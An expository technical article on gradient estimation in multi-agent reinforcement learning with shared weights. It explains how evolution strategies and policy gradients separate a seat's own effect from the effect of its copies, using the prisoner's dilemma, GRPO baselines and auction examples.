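# Using evolution strategies to measure how a shared policy affects itself through its copies

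## One policy in several seats

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in a game or simulation that contains other players. Designers often use one neural network for all the players. Each player acts on its own view of the game, but the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine how every player responds to what it observes. When training changes the weights, it therefore affects a player's score both through that player's own play and through the play of the others. Evolution strategies (ES), an old family of optimisation methods, are convenient for measuring these two effects separately. They add random noise to the weights, score the result and move the weights towards the noise that scored well.

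A *game* here is any situation with set rules in which the players' choices, and possibly luck, determine what each player receives. That amount is the player's *payoff*, which reinforcement learning papers usually call "return" or "reward". A *seat* is one player position, such as White in chess. A *policy* is a rule that turns what a player observes into probabilities for its possible actions. If the player is a neural network, its weights determine the policy. When a single set of weights determines the play of every seat, the seats have *shared parameters*.

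In a typical case, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on two-player games written out as text, with the same model playing both seats. The payoff is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Seats that share parameters can still make different moves, because they usually observe different things and a designer can also tell the network which seat it occupies. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the language model whether it is player 0 or player 1 in tic-tac-toe, a small poker game or a negotiation. One set of weights can then encode quite different strategies for the two roles.

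Researchers share one policy among players mostly for efficiency. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, trace the practice to work of 2016 and 2017, which pooled the experience of all players to train one network. A ten-player game then yields ten sequences of observations, actions and payoffs for training the same weights. With large language models, sharing also saves memory, since a second full model on the same hardware would take up a lot of it. Liu and colleagues cite this saving and add that sharing helps learning, because whenever the model gets better at one role, it meets a stronger opponent in the other. Against an opponent that never changes, the learner can find one weakness and keep exploiting it.

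A game is *symmetric* if a player's payoff depends only on its own strategy and the strategies of the others, and not on which player it is. Chess is not symmetric because White moves first. In an example from Vadori and colleagues, two people each submit a chess program without knowing which colour it will play. If a coin toss assigns the colours, the contest between the programs is symmetric even though the game on the board is not. Most games with unequal seats can be made symmetric in the same way, by averaging the payoff over a random assignment of seats and using that average as the payoff.

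### A payoff with two arguments

Let $J(x, y)$ be the expected payoff of a seat that plays policy $x$ while all other seats play policy $y$. (Vadori and colleagues call this function $V$.) When the seats share parameters, $x$ and $y$ are always equal, so we only observe $J(x, x)$ in ordinary play. The function is useful because it also covers cases where one seat departs from the common policy, or where every seat but one does.

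A small change in the weights alters a seat's payoff by two routes. The seat itself plays differently, and the slope of $J$ in its first argument gives the effect of that. This is the *own-seat term*. The copies in the other seats also play differently, and the slope in the second argument gives the effect of that. This is the *copy term*. Their sum is the *full derivative*, the slope of a seat's payoff when every seat changes together:

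$$\frac{d}{dx}J(x,x) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}}_{\text{own-seat term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial y}}_{\text{copy term}}, \quad \text{both evaluated at } y = x.$$

In a real network, $x$ and $y$ are long lists of weights, and each term is a list of slopes, one per weight. With more than two seats, the copy term covers changing the weights in all the other seats at once.

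The one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows how much the terms can differ. Two players each choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. Each entry in the table is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

A policy in this game is a single number, the probability of cooperating. Let $x$ be that probability for the seat in question and $y$ the probability for the other seat. Weighting each payoff by the chance of its cell gives

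$$J(x,y) = 3xy + 0\cdot x(1-y) + 5(1-x)y + (1-x)(1-y) = 1 - x + 4y - xy.$$

The own-seat term is $-1 - y$ and the copy term is $4 - x$. At $x = y = 0.5$ they are −1.5 and +3.5, so the full derivative is +2. Following the own-seat term alone would therefore reduce cooperation, while following the full derivative would increase it.

Finite steps make the same point without calculus. With both seats at 0.5, each expects 2.25. If one seat alone moves to 0.6 its payoff falls to 2.10. If only the other seat moves to 0.6, the first seat's payoff rises to 2.60. If both move, it rises to 2.44. (The two separate effects, −0.15 and +0.35, add up to 0.20 rather than 0.19; the missing 0.01 comes from the product $xy$ and becomes negligible for small steps.)

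The disagreement holds at every value of $x$, not only at the midpoint. The own-seat term lies between −1 and −2 whatever the other player does, so defection always gives the higher payoff. The full derivative is $3 - 2x$, which is never below 1. Training that followed the own-seat term would end with both seats defecting and a payoff of 1 each, while training that followed the full derivative would end with both cooperating and a payoff of 3 each.

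Both slopes are correct. The own-seat term is the right quantity for a player who can change only its own conduct, and it is the one that matters for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing alone. But when seats share parameters, no seat changes alone. Suppose a training step follows the own-seat term and lowers the common probability from 0.5 to 0.4. A seat that made this move alone would gain 0.15. But the step changes both seats, and each seat's payoff drops from 2.25 to 2.04, because the copy term affects payoffs whether or not the training procedure accounts for it.

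### Two ways to estimate a slope

For a game of any complexity, nobody can write down $J$ and differentiate it. Training procedures instead estimate its slopes from played games, which requires random variation. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compares adding that variation to the actions with adding it to the weights.

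Policy gradients put it in the actions. The policy picks its moves at random according to its own probabilities, and the procedure then makes the moves that preceded a high payoff more likely and the moves that preceded a low payoff less likely. For a seat $i$ with payoff $R_i$ and actions $a_i$, the estimate is the average over many games of

$$R_i \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p_\theta(a_i)$ is the probability that the policy gave to those actions, and $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the list of slopes with respect to each weight. In the prisoner's dilemma at 0.5, the log-probability of cooperating has slope +2 and that of defecting has slope −2. A seat that cooperates earns 1.5 on average and a seat that defects earns 3. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages ½ · 1.5 · 2 − ½ · 3 · 2 = −1.5, which is the own-seat term.

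Current self-play systems use this form. In SPIRAL, each role's payoff multiplies the log-probabilities of that role's own turns, and the update sums the two roles. Li and colleagues describe the opponent as a copy of the current policy "through which no gradient is taken". They have good reason to work seat by seat, because their games are zero-sum. One seat wins exactly what the other loses, so the payoff averaged over both seats is zero for every policy and can't be improved. Vadori and colleagues prove in general that, with shared parameters, this kind of update follows, on average, the own-seat term of a randomly chosen seat.

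Evolution strategies put the random variation in the weights. The procedure draws a list of random numbers $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution, one for each weight, scales it by a small constant $\sigma$, adds it to the weights and plays with the result. The score of the perturbed weights is their *fitness*, $F$, a word that the method keeps from its biological inspiration. The estimate is the average over many draws of

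$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon.$$

The formula gives a slope, which is easiest to see when $F$ is nearly a straight line over the range of the noise. The fitness is then a constant plus $\sigma$ times the slope times $\epsilon$. Multiplying by $\epsilon$ and averaging removes the constant, because the noise is as often positive as negative, and leaves the slope. When $F$ is curved, the formula gives the slope of the fitness averaged over nearby weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, for a broad class of fitness functions, this slope approaches the ordinary slope as the number of weights $d$ grows, provided that $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$.

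In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with the same perturbed policy in both seats, each seat scores 2.44 at a cooperation probability of 0.6 and 2.04 at 0.4. The difference of 0.40 over a distance of 0.2 gives a slope of +2, which is the full derivative. The policy-gradient calculation gave −1.5 for the same game, policy and seat's payoff.

The gap comes from where the randomness enters. Action noise is drawn afresh for each seat at each move, and the per-seat formula credits a payoff only to the moves of the seat that earned it. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (Martínez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that noise in the weights enters once, at the start of an episode, and stays until the end. If every seat uses those weights, every seat carries the same noise, and the score reflects its effect on all of their moves. An experimenter can also use ES to perturb one seat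 and leave the rest on the original weights, but this measures that seat's own-seat term instead.

The earliest evolution strategies, in the 1960s, compared one parent with one mutated offspring and kept the better of the two, without estimating a slope. Later versions, called natural evolution strategies, replaced this choice with a weighted sum over all the offspring, which is the formula above. Salimans and colleagues applied that version to deep learning, training networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. With 1,440 processors working in parallel, they needed less than ten minutes to teach a simulated humanoid to walk. The processors exchanged little data because each sent the others only one number per episode, its score, and used shared random seeds to reconstruct the others' noise. On Atari, an hour of ES gave better results than a day of training with A3C, a standard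 policy-gradient method, on 23 games and worse results on 28.

ES has since had a mixed record as a way to train networks. On the Atari game Breakout, Martínez and colleagues got mean scores of around 30 from a conventional deep learning method and about 1.5 from ES with the same image input. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 perturbed models per step, and reported higher accuracy than reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle.

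In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that ES kept improving a model with only 30 perturbed copies, few for so many weights, even during long stretches of training when all 30 scored below the unperturbed model. The weighted sum of their noise still improved the model because the differences among their scores carried information about which directions were better. This is reassuring for using ES as a measuring device, since a measurement also depends on differences between scores and doesn't require any perturbation to beat the original.

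Evolution strategies also help because the fitness can be any number computed after the perturbed weights have produced all their outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses this property outside a game. Its score depends on how a model's direct answer relates to its separate answer about what it knows, so one perturbation affects both outputs before they are scored. A seat's payoff among its copies has the same structure, since one perturbation affects all the copies' actions before the payoff is computed.

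### Influence through weights and influence through moves

Players can also affect each other in a more ordinary way that is easy to confuse with the copy term. In most games, players observe each other's moves and react to them, whether or not they have anything in common. For example, a high bid may scare off the next bidder, and a player who defects today may face retaliation tomorrow.

In a sequential version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move and always copies it. The first player then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so if it cooperates with probability $x$, its expected payoff is $1 + 2x$, which has a slope of +2. The full derivative in the simultaneous game at 0.5 also happens to be +2, but here the whole slope is the own-seat term, because the second player's policy of repeating what it saw stays fixed and only its move changes in response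 to the first player's.

Both estimators count this kind of influence. $J(x, y)$ is an expected payoff over whole games, so it already includes every reaction of policy $y$ to the moves of a seat on $x$. The per-seat policy gradient picks up these reactions through the payoff. For example, if cooperating led to a payoff of 3, cooperating becomes more likely. ES picks them up in the same way, even with noise in the first seat only. The update holds the opponent's *policy* fixed, but in a turn-based game the opponent's moves still depend on the position in front of it. Li and colleagues write of "the opponent's actions held fixed as part of the environment", which could be misread as excluding these reactions.

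The copy term measures the effect of changing the policy in the other seats. These seats change together because they use the same weights, not because of one seat's moves, so they would do so even if they could never observe each other. In the simultaneous, one-shot game, neither player has anything to react to, so the +3.5 can only have come through the weights. In longer games, both kinds of influence occur. For example, a weight change that makes a policy quicker to retaliate also alters how the copies react. The effect of the altered reaction belongs to the copy term, while the effect of provoking the old reaction belongs to the own-seat term.

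Cooperation between copies is weak evidence about how they were trained, because a per-seat policy gradient can produce it in the sequential game through reactions to earlier moves alone. Using one model in every seat doesn't guarantee that a seat gets credit for changes in its copies, since SPIRAL and GameSmith both do this and give no such credit. The practical question about a training procedure is whether a seat's score credits what its copies did differently. This depends on whose actions the seat's payoff multiplies for a policy gradient, and on which seats played with the perturbed weights for evolution strategies.

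## What each gradient estimator counts

Policy gradients and evolution strategies rest on the same identity from probability theory. Let $z$ be a random outcome whose probability $P_\theta(z)$ depends on the weights $\theta$, and let $R(z)$ be the payoff that comes with it. The expected payoff is the sum of $P_\theta(z)R(z)$ over all outcomes, and a change in the weights affects only the probabilities. The slope of $\log P$ equals the slope of $P$ divided by $P$, so

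$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_z R(z)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(z) = \sum_z P_\theta(z)\,R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over outcomes. A program can estimate the last expression from played games. It multiplies each payoff by the slope of the log-probability of what happened, and takes the mean. Statisticians call this a *likelihood-ratio* estimator, and its basic version in reinforcement learning goes by the name REINFORCE.

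When several seats share the weights, the identity does not specify what the random outcome $z$ is or whose log-probabilities go into the product. The estimators below differ only in these two choices.

### Noise in the weights

In ES the random outcome is the set of perturbed weights, $w = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$. These follow a normal distribution centred on $\theta$, with a density proportional to $\exp(-|w-\theta|^2/2\sigma^2)$. The logarithm of this density has slope $(w-\theta)/\sigma^2$ in $\theta$, which is just $\epsilon/\sigma$. Putting that into the identity gives

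$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

The right-hand side is the ES formula from the previous section. Salimans and colleagues derive it the same way and note its similarity to REINFORCE. So ES is also a likelihood-ratio method, applied to a game that starts with one extra random move, the choice of weights.

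When every seat plays with the same $w$, one seat's score is $J(w, w)$. The fitness is therefore $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \theta)$, and as $\sigma$ shrinks, the estimate approaches the full derivative of $J(\theta, \theta)$. The credit cannot be split between seats because they all act on the same draw of noise, which has a single log-density.

In the prisoner's dilemma, $F(x) = 1 + 3x - x^2$. Averaging over the noise gives $1 + 3x - x^2 - \sigma^2$, so the slope is still $3 - 2x$, or +2 at $x = 0.5$, for any $\sigma$ small enough to keep the cooperation probability between 0 and 1.

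The +2 can be derived from the four outcomes. If each seat independently cooperates with probability $x$, mutual cooperation has probability $x^2$, each of the two mixed outcomes has probability $x(1-x)$, and mutual defection has probability $(1-x)^2$. At $x = 0.5$ the slopes of these probabilities are +1, 0, 0 and −1. Multiplying them by the first seat's payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and adding the results gives 3 − 1 = 2. The payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, which makes defection attractive to a single player, does not contribute, because a small change in the shared $x$ around 0.5 leaves the probability of each mixed outcome unchanged to first order.

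### Noise in the actions, credited seat by seat

A policy gradient takes the random outcome to be the complete record of a game, $\tau$, with every chance event and every move. The probability of the record is a product: the probability of the chance events, times the probability of each seat's moves given what that seat had observed. The logarithm turns the product into a sum,

$$\log P(\tau) = \log(\text{chance}) + \sum_i \log p_\theta(a_i),$$

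in which the chance term doesn't depend on the weights.

To get the own-seat term, suppose for a moment that each seat $i$ has its own weights $\theta_i$. Differentiate seat $i$'s expected payoff with respect to $\theta_i$ alone, and set all the weights equal afterwards. Only one term of the sum contains $\theta_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = \mathbb{E}\big[R_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_i)\big].$$

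This is the per-seat likelihood-ratio estimator. The other seats' reactions to seat $i$'s moves enter only through the payoff $R_i$.

The separate weights are only a device for the derivation, since nobody can change one seat's weights alone in a shared network. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) faces the same problem with infinitely many players on one network, and solves it by differentiating with respect to strategies. One player at a time switches to a slightly different strategy while the rest keep theirs, and the method takes the derivative of the average payoff to the player who switched.

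The next table shows the calculation for the prisoner's dilemma when each seat cooperates with probability 0.5, so each outcome has probability ¼. Columns $s_1$ and $s_2$ give the slope of the log-probability of each seat's move.

| Seat 1, seat 2 | $R_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $R_1 s_1$ | $R_1 s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | +2 | +2 | +6 | +6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
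| Defect, cooperate | 5 | −2 | +2 | −10 | +10 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Average** | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | +3.5 |

The own-seat term, the average of $R_1 s_1$, is −1.5, and the copy term, the average of $R_1 s_2$, is +3.5. A per-seat estimator never computes $R_1 s_2$, although every game provides the numbers needed for it.

### What pooled training improves

Training systems usually compute the per-seat estimate for every seat and average the results. This does not restore the copy term, even though every seat's experience now goes into the update. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second seat's payoff times the slope of its own log-probability comes to +6, −10, 0 and −2 over the four outcomes, which again averages −1.5, so pooling just adds a second estimate of the same quantity.

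Vadori and colleagues state the general result as their Proposition 1. Let $\hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the expected payoff of a randomly chosen seat that plays $\pi_1$ while all the others play $\pi_2$. With unlimited data, the pooled gradient equals the slope of $\hat V$ in its first argument, with both arguments at the current policy. This is because each seat's estimate is the slope of its payoff in its own policy, and averaging these slopes gives the slope of the average payoff. One update therefore amounts to putting every seat on the current policy, picking one at random, changing its policy to raise its payoff while the others' policies stay fixed, and then moving all the seats to the changed policy.

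This kind of training can converge only where no such change helps. Vadori and colleagues call a policy $\pi^*$ a *shared equilibrium* if a randomly chosen seat can't raise its expected payoff by switching to another policy while the others keep $\pi^*$. Formally, it is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player picks a whole policy and the payoff is $\hat V$.

They also prove that self-play reaches such a point, or comes within any chosen margin $\epsilon$ of it, under a condition they call *extended transitivity*. This requires a bounded measure of skill, $T$, that rises by at least a fixed amount whenever a seat gains more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. Chess plausibly has such a measure, but rock-paper-scissors does not, because successive improvements lead back to the starting strategy. *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market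 Simulations* (Vadori, Ardon and colleagues, 2022) extends the proof to actual gradient steps, but only for policies with a separate parameter for every situation and action, which a neural network does not have.

The prisoner's dilemma satisfies extended transitivity. A seat that moves from $x$ to $y$ while the other stays at $x$ gains $(x-y)(1+x)$. If this gain exceeds $\epsilon$, then $x - y$ exceeds $\epsilon/2$, so the probability of defecting works as the measure of skill. The theorem then guarantees that self-play approaches mutual defection, where each seat gets 1, the lowest payoff available when both seats play the same policy. The 2022 paper suggests testing for extended transitivity by checking that the shared policy's reward rises more or less steadily during training. Here the reward falls steadily from 2.25 towards 1 even though the condition holds, so a falling reward isn't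 evidence against the condition.

The 2022 paper shows that shared equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game if the network observes which seat it occupies and can represent any strategy for each seat. This is because a policy change that raises a lone deviator's average payoff across seats must raise the payoff in at least one seat. So per-seat training with shared weights targets the same equilibria as training separate players, with more data per game.

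### One payoff credited to every seat's actions

To make a policy gradient return the full derivative, keep all the terms of the sum. Every seat really does use the same $\theta$, so differentiating seat 1's expected payoff with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R_1 \sum_j \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_j)\Big].$$

The joint likelihood-ratio estimator multiplies one seat's payoff by the sum of the log-probability slopes of everybody's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the products $R_1(s_1 + s_2)$ are +12, 0, 0 and −4, with an average of +2. Each outcome has probability ¼, so the outcomes contribute 3, 0, 0 and −1 to this average, the same contributions as in the ES calculation.

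*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) uses this estimator. The method mainly trains an agent against an opponent that approximates the best response to that agent. Agents trained this way can learn to exploit opponents that give in, and then do badly against themselves. To counter this, the method adds a self-play step that multiplies the agent's return by the log-probability gradients of both players' moves.

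In a prisoner's dilemma repeated for six rounds, agents trained with the self-play step learned tit-for-tat, which means they cooperated first and then repeated the other player's last move. Agents trained without it learned the same replies but opened with defection, so two copies would defect against each other throughout. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coloured coins on a small grid and can take each other's, agents trained with the self-play step earned 0.33 against copies of themselves, while two players that always cooperate earn 0.34. This comparison supports the claim that the joint update promotes cooperation between copies. But because the alternative had no self-play step at all, we can't tell how a per-seat self-play step would have done.

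A policy gradient can include the copy term, and ES can leave it out by perturbing only one seat. In this respect the two methods differ only in their default. ES normally perturbs the weights that all seats share, so it counts the effect of every seat, while the usual policy gradient formula counts only one seat's effect unless someone adds the terms for the others.

### One seat's payoff and the group's total

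The two estimators that return the full derivative do not use the other seats' payoffs, but in a symmetric game they still follow the gradient of the group's total payoff.

Take $n$ seats with separate weights for the moment, and let $U_i(\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_n)$ be the expected payoff of seat $i$. The total is $W = U_1 + \cdots + U_n$. If only seat 1 changes, the slope of the total is

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial \theta_1} = \frac{\partial U_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \sum_{j \neq 1} \frac{\partial U_j}{\partial \theta_1}.$$

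The terms in the sum describe what seat 1's change does to each of the others. In a symmetric game we can swap the labels of seats 1 and $j$ without altering anything, and when all the weights are equal the swap leaves us at the same point. What seat 1's change does to seat $j$ is therefore the same as what seat $j$'s change does to seat 1:

$$\frac{\partial U_j}{\partial \theta_1} = \frac{\partial U_1}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

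Substituting this turns the sum into the effect of all the other seats' changes on seat 1, which is the copy term. Hence

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial \theta_1} = \frac{\partial U_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \sum_{j\neq 1}\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,\theta).$$

The full derivative of one seat's payoff equals the effect of one seat's change on the sum of all seats' payoffs. If all $n$ seats change at once, the gradient of that sum is $n$ times as large and points in the same direction.

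We can check this in the prisoner's dilemma, where the two payoffs sum to 6, 5, 5 and 2 over the four outcomes. Multiplying these sums by $s_1$, the slope for the first seat's move alone, gives +12, +10, −10 and −4, which average +2. The joint estimator has the same average, although its terms are +12, 0, 0 and −4.

Aghajohari and colleagues prove the two-player version for games with many steps, which is why they call their extra step self-play with reward sharing. Scoring ES on an individual payoff therefore doesn't make the training selfish. Using one seat's payoff as the fitness optimizes the same objective as using the sum of all payoffs, but at a different speed.

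This also limits what such training can produce. Aghajohari and colleagues observe that agents trained on the collective return of a repeated prisoner's dilemma would always cooperate. When every player runs the same policy, there is no outsider to exploit it, so punishing defectors does not raise the collective return. They therefore use the joint update to supplement training against a tough opponent.

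In a symmetric zero-sum game the total payoff is always zero, so the full derivative is zero at every policy and the copy term exactly cancels the own-seat term. ES with the same noise in both seats then returns only sampling error. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter form of this cancellation for GRPO, a common policy gradient method for language models. Each output of the model proposes strategies for both roles and receives the payoff $r$ for one role and $-r$ for the other. The two payoffs multiply the same log-probability, so the training signal is zero in every sample as well as on average. This per-sample cancellation doesn't apply when separate copies of the policy play the two roles, and such games are usually trained one seat at a time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes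 self-play in symmetric zero-sum games as a problem for standard single-agent methods such as PPO, another policy gradient method.

### Seats with different roles

The proof relied on swapping two seats, and the swap fails when the seats differ. ES on seat 1's payoff still returns the full derivative of that payoff, but this is no longer the gradient of the total payoff.

In a simple game, one seat, the giver, can give up 1 point so that the other seat, the receiver, gains 3. The receiver has no choices. If the policy gives with probability $g$, the giver's expected payoff is $-g$ and the receiver's is $3g$. ES on the giver's payoff returns a gradient of −1, which trains the policy to stop giving, while ES on the receiver's payoff returns +3, which trains it to give every time. The total payoff, $2g$, has slope +2.

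Suppose one network plays both colours in a chess game and can tell which colour it has. Using ES on White's payoff alone would train it to play well as White and badly as Black, since both help White win.

Averaging the payoff over seats, or assigning the roles at random, restores a slightly weaker form of the result. The full derivative of the average payoff equals the expected effect on the total payoff of changing the policy in one randomly chosen seat. In the giving game, the average payoff is $g$, with slope +1. Changing the giver's policy alters the total at rate 2 and changing the receiver's alters it at rate 0, so the average rate is also 1. Aghajohari and colleagues need a similar assumption even when the rules are symmetric, that each starting position is as likely from one player's side as from the other's.

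Averaging has drawbacks. Here +1 combines a loss to one role with a gain to the other, so an experimenter can't tell from the number alone that the giver would be better off keeping its money. The number also depends on the units in which each role's payoff is counted. Even if the network uses entirely separate weights for the two roles, so that no weight affects more than one seat's play, ES on the average payoff will still adjust the giver's weights for the receiver's benefit, because the receiver's payoff is part of the score. A per-seat estimator in the same game gives the giver's weights a slope of −1 and the receiver's a slope of 0.

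### Baselines taken from the other seats

Most policy gradients subtract a *baseline*, such as the average payoff in recent games, from the raw payoff, because the estimate is less noisy when payoffs are centred around zero. This leaves the expected result unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the seat's own actions. The slope of a log-probability averages zero (as in the $s_1$ and $s_2$ columns of the table), so its product with an unrelated number also averages zero.

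Using another seat's payoff as a baseline is risky, because a seat's own actions usually affect that payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, $R_1 - R_2$ is 0, −5, +5 and 0 over the four outcomes. Multiplying by $s_1$ gives 0, −10, −10 and 0, which average −5. This is the own-seat term *minus* the copy term, −1.5 − 3.5, so the baseline makes the push towards defection more than three times as strong.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that GRPO does this whenever one answer's reward depends on the others. GRPO has a language model write $K$ answers to the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward exceeds the group's average. When the reward also depends on the rest of the group, for instance because it favours variety, the answers are in effect $K$ seats of a game played by one policy. Up to a constant factor, the expected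 update is

$$\text{own-seat term} + \alpha \times \text{copy term}, \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

A baseline unrelated to the group gives $\alpha = 0$, and the true gradient of the group's average reward has $\alpha = +1$. GRPO in effect scores each answer relative to the average of the others in its group, and these relative scores always sum to zero. Larger groups bring GRPO's $\alpha$ closer to 0 but never make it positive.

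Gao and colleagues checked the formula by enumerating every combination of answers in small random games, where it held to within rounding error. They then trained a nine-billion-parameter language model to answer survey questions as a randomly selected adult of a given country would, so its answers should vary as the population's do. An answer's reward rose with its popularity in that country and fell if groupmates gave the same answer. The table shows their results for groups of two beside the slopes from the prisoner's dilemma. The error, measured on unseen questions, is the squared distance between the model's distribution of answers and the country's. It was 0.197 before training.

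| Weight on the copy term | Estimator | Slope in the prisoner's dilemma | Survey error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Team-GRPO | +2 | 0.081 |
| 0 | Baseline unrelated to the group | −1.5 | 0.131 |
| −1 | GRPO with two answers | −5 | 0.491 |

GRPO's own scaling would halve the −5 without changing its sign. In a group of two answers, both receive the same penalty for coinciding, so the penalty cancels out of the difference between their rewards. That difference then depends only on popularity, so the model collapsed onto the most popular answer. On 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of its samples were the same. Groups of four and eight ended with errors of about 0.18, little better than no training.

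Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO as a correction. It credits each answer with the whole group's reward, minus a baseline computed without that answer. This credit estimates the one-seat effect on the total payoff from the symmetric-game proof, using noise in the actions. The comparison of the three estimators is good evidence that the copy term matters outside toy games, since all three trained the same model on the same reward and differed in expectation only in the weight on that term.

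Gao and colleagues add that multi-agent versions of GRPO are unaffected if their baselines come from independent games. Which slope a policy gradient follows therefore depends on where its baseline comes from and whose actions each payoff multiplies.

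## Choosing which seats receive a perturbation

With evolution strategies, the experimenter decides which effect to measure by choosing which seats play with noisy weights. Suppose seat 1 plays with weights $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_1$ and all the other seats play with $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_2$. When $\sigma$ is small, seat 1's payoff is approximately

$$F_1 \approx J(\theta,\theta) + \sigma\,(A\cdot\epsilon_1 + B\cdot\epsilon_2),$$

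where $A$ is the own-seat term, $B$ is the copy term, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The constant $J(\theta,\theta)$ drops out of the ES average, so the result depends only on which seats had noise and on whose noise multiplied the payoff.

The next table gives seat 1's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma when each seat cooperates with probability 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. The unperturbed probability is 0.5, and the other two are perturbations of 0.1 in either direction.

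| | Seat 2 at 0.4 | Seat 2 at 0.5 | Seat 2 at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seat 1 at 0.4** | 2.04 | 2.40 | 2.76 |
| **Seat 1 at 0.5** | 1.90 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| **Seat 1 at 0.6** | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.44 |

Each design uses different cells of this grid:

- With the same noise in both seats, only the corners 2.04 and 2.44 occur, which give the full derivative, +2, as before.
- With noise in seat 1 only, the middle column applies. The payoff falls from 2.40 to 2.10, which gives the own-seat term, −1.5.
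- With noise in seat 2 only, the middle row applies. Seat 1's payoff rises from 1.90 to 2.60, which gives the copy term, +3.5. Here the payoff comes from a seat without noise, and the noise that multiplies it comes from the other seat.
- With independent noise in each seat, all four corners occur equally often. The bottom two average 2.10 and the top two 2.40, which gives −1.5 again. The left two average 1.90 and the right two 2.60, which gives +3.5.

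Independent noise therefore gives both terms from the same games. Multiplying seat 1's payoff by its own noise gives the own-seat term, and multiplying it by the other seat's noise gives the copy term. With more than two seats, the copy term uses the sum of all the other seats' noise.

### Noise in one seat

The best-known use of the one-seat design is in auctions. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder privately knows what the item is worth to it and submits one bid. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. A policy turns a bidder's valuation into a bid. *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks* (Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues, 2021) trains such policies to find equilibria that nobody has been able to derive analytically.

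They use ES because the ordinary gradient fails in auctions, as a companion paper by the same group explains (Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues, 2021, *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*). In any single auction, slightly changing a losing bid leaves the payoff unchanged, while slightly lowering a winning bid raises the payoff because the bidder still wins and pays less. The gradient therefore misses the benefit of a higher bid, which is that it turns some losses into wins. When Heidekrüger and colleagues trained bidders with the ordinary gradient, every bidder ended up bidding zero. Noise in the weights moves bids by finite amounts, so the change in the chance of winning affects the average payoff over many auctions.

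The algorithm, called neural pseudogradient ascent, takes the bidders one at a time. It draws 64 perturbations of a bidder's weights and plays each against the other bidders' unperturbed policies over a large batch of simulated auctions. It then estimates the bidder's gradient by averaging the perturbations, each weighted by its payoff minus the payoff of the unperturbed policy. Once every bidder has an estimate, all of them update at once. In a variant for symmetric auctions, all bidders share one network.

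A small example shows what depends on the choice of seats. Let two bidders have valuations drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and let a policy bid a fixed share of its valuation. A bidder that bids share $x$ against a rival that bids share $y$, with $x \le y$, wins with probability $xv/y$ when its valuation is $v$. It keeps $(1-x)v$ when it wins. The average of $v^2$ is ⅓, so

$$J(x,y) = \frac{x(1-x)}{3y}.$$

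(The formula for $x > y$ is different but has the same slopes at $x = y$.) At $x = y$ the own-seat term is $(1-2x)/3x$. It is positive below ½ and negative above, so one-seat training settles at bidding half the valuation, which is the Nash equilibrium. The copy term is $-(1-x)/3x$, since a rival that bids more always hurts. The two add up to −⅓ at every $x$. With the same noise in both seats, ES would therefore lower the bids all the way to zero, and the bidders would in effect collude against the seller. (Bids of zero aren't proof of collusion, though, since the ordinary gradient produces them too, for an unrelated reason.)

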